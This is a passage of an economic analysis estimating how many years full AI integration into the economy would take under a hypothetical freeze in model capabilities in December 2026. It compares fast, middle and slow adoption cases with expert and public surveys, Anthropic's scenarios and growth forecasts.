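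The estimate uses three milestones. The economy reaches the first when AI assists with 90 percent of the working hours in which it could feasibly help, and the second when firms have reorganised 90 percent of the work worth reorganising. The third, and the only one that counts as full integration, is when 90 percent of the long-run productivity gain has arrived.

### From hours of use to productivity

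Workers used AI in 4.1 percent of working hours in November 2024, 6.3 percent in May 2026 and 5.3 percent in August 2026. The fast case takes the May figure as the latest level and a ceiling of 15 percent. The slow case takes the August figure and a ceiling of 50 percent. The middle case averages the two figures, which gives 5.8 percent at the start of July, and assumes a ceiling of 30 percent. Its growth rate is

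r = [ln(5.8 ÷ 24.2) − ln(4.1 ÷ 25.9)] ÷ 1.625 = 0.255,

where 1.625 is the number of years between the observations. Use then reaches 90 percent of the ceiling after (2.197 + 1.429) ÷ 0.255 = 14.2 years, or 13.8 years after the freeze.

Firms would still have to redesign the work that people had only just begun to do with AI. The slow case adds 32 months for this, which is how long the insurer's claims project took. The middle case adds 27.5 months, assuming agents halve that project's work on records and testing. The fast case adds 16 months, which is how long a later project took when it reused earlier work.

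The calculation does not add the time the insurer needs for all 40 of its processes, because most of those projects would run while AI use was still spreading. The whole programme would take 4 years in the fast case, 9 in the middle one and 21 in the slow one. In each case, that is less time than AI use would take to spread. But the fast case only works for firms that can run about 20 projects at once. A firm that ran ten at a time, with help from agents but no reuse, would need 9 years for the programme alone, longer than the 6.5 years the fast case allows.

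Rules more often restrict what AI may decide than whether a person may use it for help, so the estimate applies legal delays only to the second and third finish lines. A tenth of the worthwhile work starts ten years late in the middle case, a fifth in the slow case, and none in the fast case. This moves the economy-wide date by much less than ten years, because the work that isn't delayed can go beyond 90 percent in the meantime.

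Finally, people whose work AI has taken over need time to become productive elsewhere. The fast case allows eight months. In a 2026 survey by Korinek and colleagues, that was about how long the median American expected a displaced worker to take to find a job in a new occupation. The middle case allows two years, enough for a retraining course, and the slow case allows four, enough for a degree.

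| | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, share of working hours | 15% | 30% | 50% | Judgement |
| Latest share of hours with AI | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | Measured |
| Growth rate *r* | 0.437 | 0.255 | 0.162 | Calculated from the two rows above |
| **Years to 90% of feasible hours** | **5.2** | **13.8** | **26.4** | |
| Redesigning the last work | + 1.3 | + 2.3 | + 2.7 | Judgement, from an invented project |
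| Legal delays | + 0 | + 2.1 | + 3.2 | Judgement |
| **Years to reorganised work** | **6.5** | **18.2** | **32.3** | |
| People moving to other work | + 0.7 | + 2.0 | + 4.0 | Judgement |
| **Years to 90% of the productivity gain** | **7.2** | **20.2** | **36.3** | |

With a freeze in December 2026, these are the dates:

| Finish line | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of feasible hours | 2032 | 2040 | 2053 |
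| Work reorganised | 2033 | 2045 | 2059 |
| 90% of the productivity gain | 2034 | 2047 | 2063 |

The fast and slow cases each combine several assumptions that push in the same direction, so each case is less likely than any one of its assumptions. The decimal places are there only so readers can check the sums.

Electrification provides a separate check. The part of its lag that seems relevant if AI stopped improving was 12 to 26 years, and the middle case's 18 years until work is reorganised falls within that range. In the fast case, firms would reorganise around AI in 6.5 years, roughly twice as fast as factories reorganised around electric motors even at the low end of that range.

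### Which inputs move the date most

The next table starts from the middle case, in which the productivity gain is 90 percent complete after 20 years, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Earlier | Later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (data ending in May or in August 2026) | 16 years | 27 years | 11 years |
| Ceiling (15% or 50% of hours) | 15 years | 24 years | 9 years |
| Reorganisation (16 months per project, or only five projects at a time) | 19 years | 23 years | 4 years |
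| Work under legal delays (none or a fifth) | 18 years | 22 years | 4 years |
| Moving to other work (8 months or 4 years) | 19 years | 22 years | 3 years |

The growth rate affects the estimate most. Which of two survey readings, taken three months apart, we treat as the latest changes the result by 11 years, about as much as the three smallest inputs combined. If a third of the growth rate came from better models, the middle case would take about 27 years instead of 20.

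The range for legal delays is narrow only because the table uses a delay of ten years. If laws barred AI from a fifth of the worthwhile work for 30 years, the economy could not reach 90 percent before year 30, however quickly everyone else adapted. Uncertainty about how long such laws last could then matter more than uncertainty about the growth rate.

Reorganisation changes the date only modestly in this calculation, partly because AI use spreads slowly enough in the middle case for firms to redesign most of their work as it spreads. Firms in the fast case don't have that much time. The insurer in that case would need 21 years instead of 6.5 if it could manage only five projects at a time without reusing any work.

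### Forecasts of how much people will use AI

Few published forecasts assume that AI stops improving. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. The experts were asked to forecast the result of a future edition of the St. Louis Fed study, or a similar one, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the question. The St. Louis Fed study uses the same worker survey as the curves above, so we can compare the numbers directly.

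The experts expected 8 percent in 2027, close to the middle curve's 7.8 percent at the end of that year. But by the end of 2030, the fast and middle curves are both at about 13 percent and the slow one is at 10. The experts' 18 percent is above the fast curve's ceiling. The simplest explanation for the gap is that the experts were forecasting the use of better models. They may also have expected existing models to spread faster than they have, since they answered before the weak August 2026 reading.

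In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the same panel gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. A freeze in December 2026 would rule out any of that improvement that had not yet happened.

Such surveys are easy to misreport. The institute at first described one result as a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that the experts had actually predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the "rapid" description when the time came.

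### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In a September 2026 paper for Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues multiply the share of work that AI affects by the share of that work people do with AI, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better models from that of wider use. They put these shares at 14 and 10 percent in mid-2026 and describe three scenarios for the start of 2030, without saying how likely each one is. The last row of the table continues their adoption curves past 2030, which the paper does not do.

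| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Year when AI does 90% of the work it affects | 2045 | 2035 | 2032 |

The middle case reaches 90 percent of feasible hours in 2040, between the modest and substantial scenarios. This only weakly supports the estimate, because the adoption figures for 2030 are assumptions. The starting points also differ, because Korinek and colleagues count pieces of work done with AI, which came to 1.4 percent of the total in mid-2026, while the worker survey counts every hour in which AI helped.

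We can impose a rough freeze on the substantial scenario. The paper approximates the gain in total factor productivity as

0.6 × share of work affected × share of that done with AI × saving,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the saving is in logarithms. For 2030 this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. If AI use spread just as fast but the work affected and the saving stayed at their mid-2026 values, the gain would be 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.35, or 1.2 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the gain would disappear.

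That probably overstates the effect of a freeze. The 14 percent is based on what people already use Claude for, and they could find new uses for a model that never changed. Still, most of the growth in a forecast can come from models that don't exist yet, even if its adoption rate is plausible.

Members of the public gave answers close to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the median respondent thought that by 2030 people would use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on a task that suited it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

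According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who reviewed a draft also disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme one worked better as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was spreading. Another year of survey data would also narrow the range between the fast and slow cases more than anything else.

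### Forecasts of growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public to predict American economic growth in 2030 and 2050. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample sizes and dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title.

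The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Respondents also forecast growth in a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person would. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5 percent, with a range for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent.

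Workers report that AI saves 26 percent of the time on the work it assists. If that holds and AI eventually assists 30 percent of work hours, the ceiling in the middle case, output per hour would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.30 × 0.26), or about 1.085 times what it would have been without AI. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. This is somewhat less than the gap between the survey's 2.5 percent and ordinary forecasts, which is 0.5 to 0.8 points, but respondents were allowing for everything that affects growth, including ageing and trade wars.

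Some economists in the survey justified modest forecasts by pointing to the decades between the spread of electricity, cars or computers and the productivity gains that followed. Their forecasts rely partly on the same history as the estimates above, so the survey can't independently confirm the length of the delay.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A freeze would settle how fast AI improves, but most of the disagreement would remain.

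In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) look further ahead, describing four 30-year scenarios for the American economy without saying how likely any of them is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
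| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

In the first scenario, GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty. In the middle case with frozen models, output per hour is about 4, 8 and 8 percent higher at the same points. The two paths are similar for two decades, then diverge because firms in the middle case have by then made nearly all the worthwhile changes. To keep adding half a point a year for 30 years, an economy would probably need better models, or much larger gains from reorganisation than time savings alone suggest.

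Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that significant job losses were very likely over "the coming couple of decades", although most of the people affected would find new work. He also said what has happened in the labour market so far has very little predictive power for the next five to fifteen years. That is a reason to distrust any long extrapolation from current data, including the middle case.

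### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts views about AI and jobs into three groups. The "alarmed", such as Amodei and Korinek, expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within 5 to 10 years and to replace a large part of white-collar labour. The "patient", such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect this to take more than 10 years and probably several decades. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it eliminates, but disagree about when this will happen.

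The other two cases finish on dates in line with the patient forecasts. The fast case finishes about as early as the alarmed forecasts predict, but partly because AI in that case can usefully assist with only 15 percent of working hours, which is far from replacing most white-collar workers. The alarmed forecasts also depend on AI capabilities continuing to improve, which a freeze would rule out.

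A freeze would also change the patient argument. Tawil divides it into three gaps: AI can't yet do many complex tasks, it isn't reliable enough, and organisations are slow to adopt it. With frozen models, better tools might narrow the first two gaps, but whatever remained would limit how far integration could go rather than delay it. Only slow adoption would still take time. Someone who is very pessimistic about current models should therefore expect integration to finish sooner after a freeze, but to achieve less.

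Some of the evidence for the patient view has also quickly become outdated. Tawil cites a best score of 4.17 percent on the Remote Labor Index in March 2026, about a quarter of what Claude Fable 5 later scored.

### Common errors and their signs

| Error | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No stated endpoint | A number of years, but no measure of what will be complete by then | "10 years of disruption" |
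| Mistaking use for integration | Evidence only about how many people or firms use AI | 86% of small businesses in one programme used AI, but 15% had fully integrated it |
| Relying on one historical case | One famous technology, with no reason for the chosen start date | Electricity took forty years |
| Counting a delay twice | A historical lag plus a separate allowance for reorganisation | Adding three years of redesign to electricity's 26 |
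| Mistaking an assumption for a result | The number of years also appears among the inputs | Universal adoption in ten years, in Tamkin and McCrory |
| Letting the ceiling move | A forecast for a future year that doesn't specify which models people will be using | 18% of working hours in 2030 |

Even an accurate forecast can give the wrong date for a freeze if the ceiling moves, and the error is easy to miss. Suppose the expert panel is right and AI assists with 18 percent of working hours at the end of 2030. A curve that has the middle case's ceiling and rises from 5.8 percent in July 2026 to 18 percent in 2030 would reach 90 percent of that ceiling in 2035, five years earlier than the middle case. But if part of the increase came from models released after December 2026, 2035 would be too early an estimate for a freeze.
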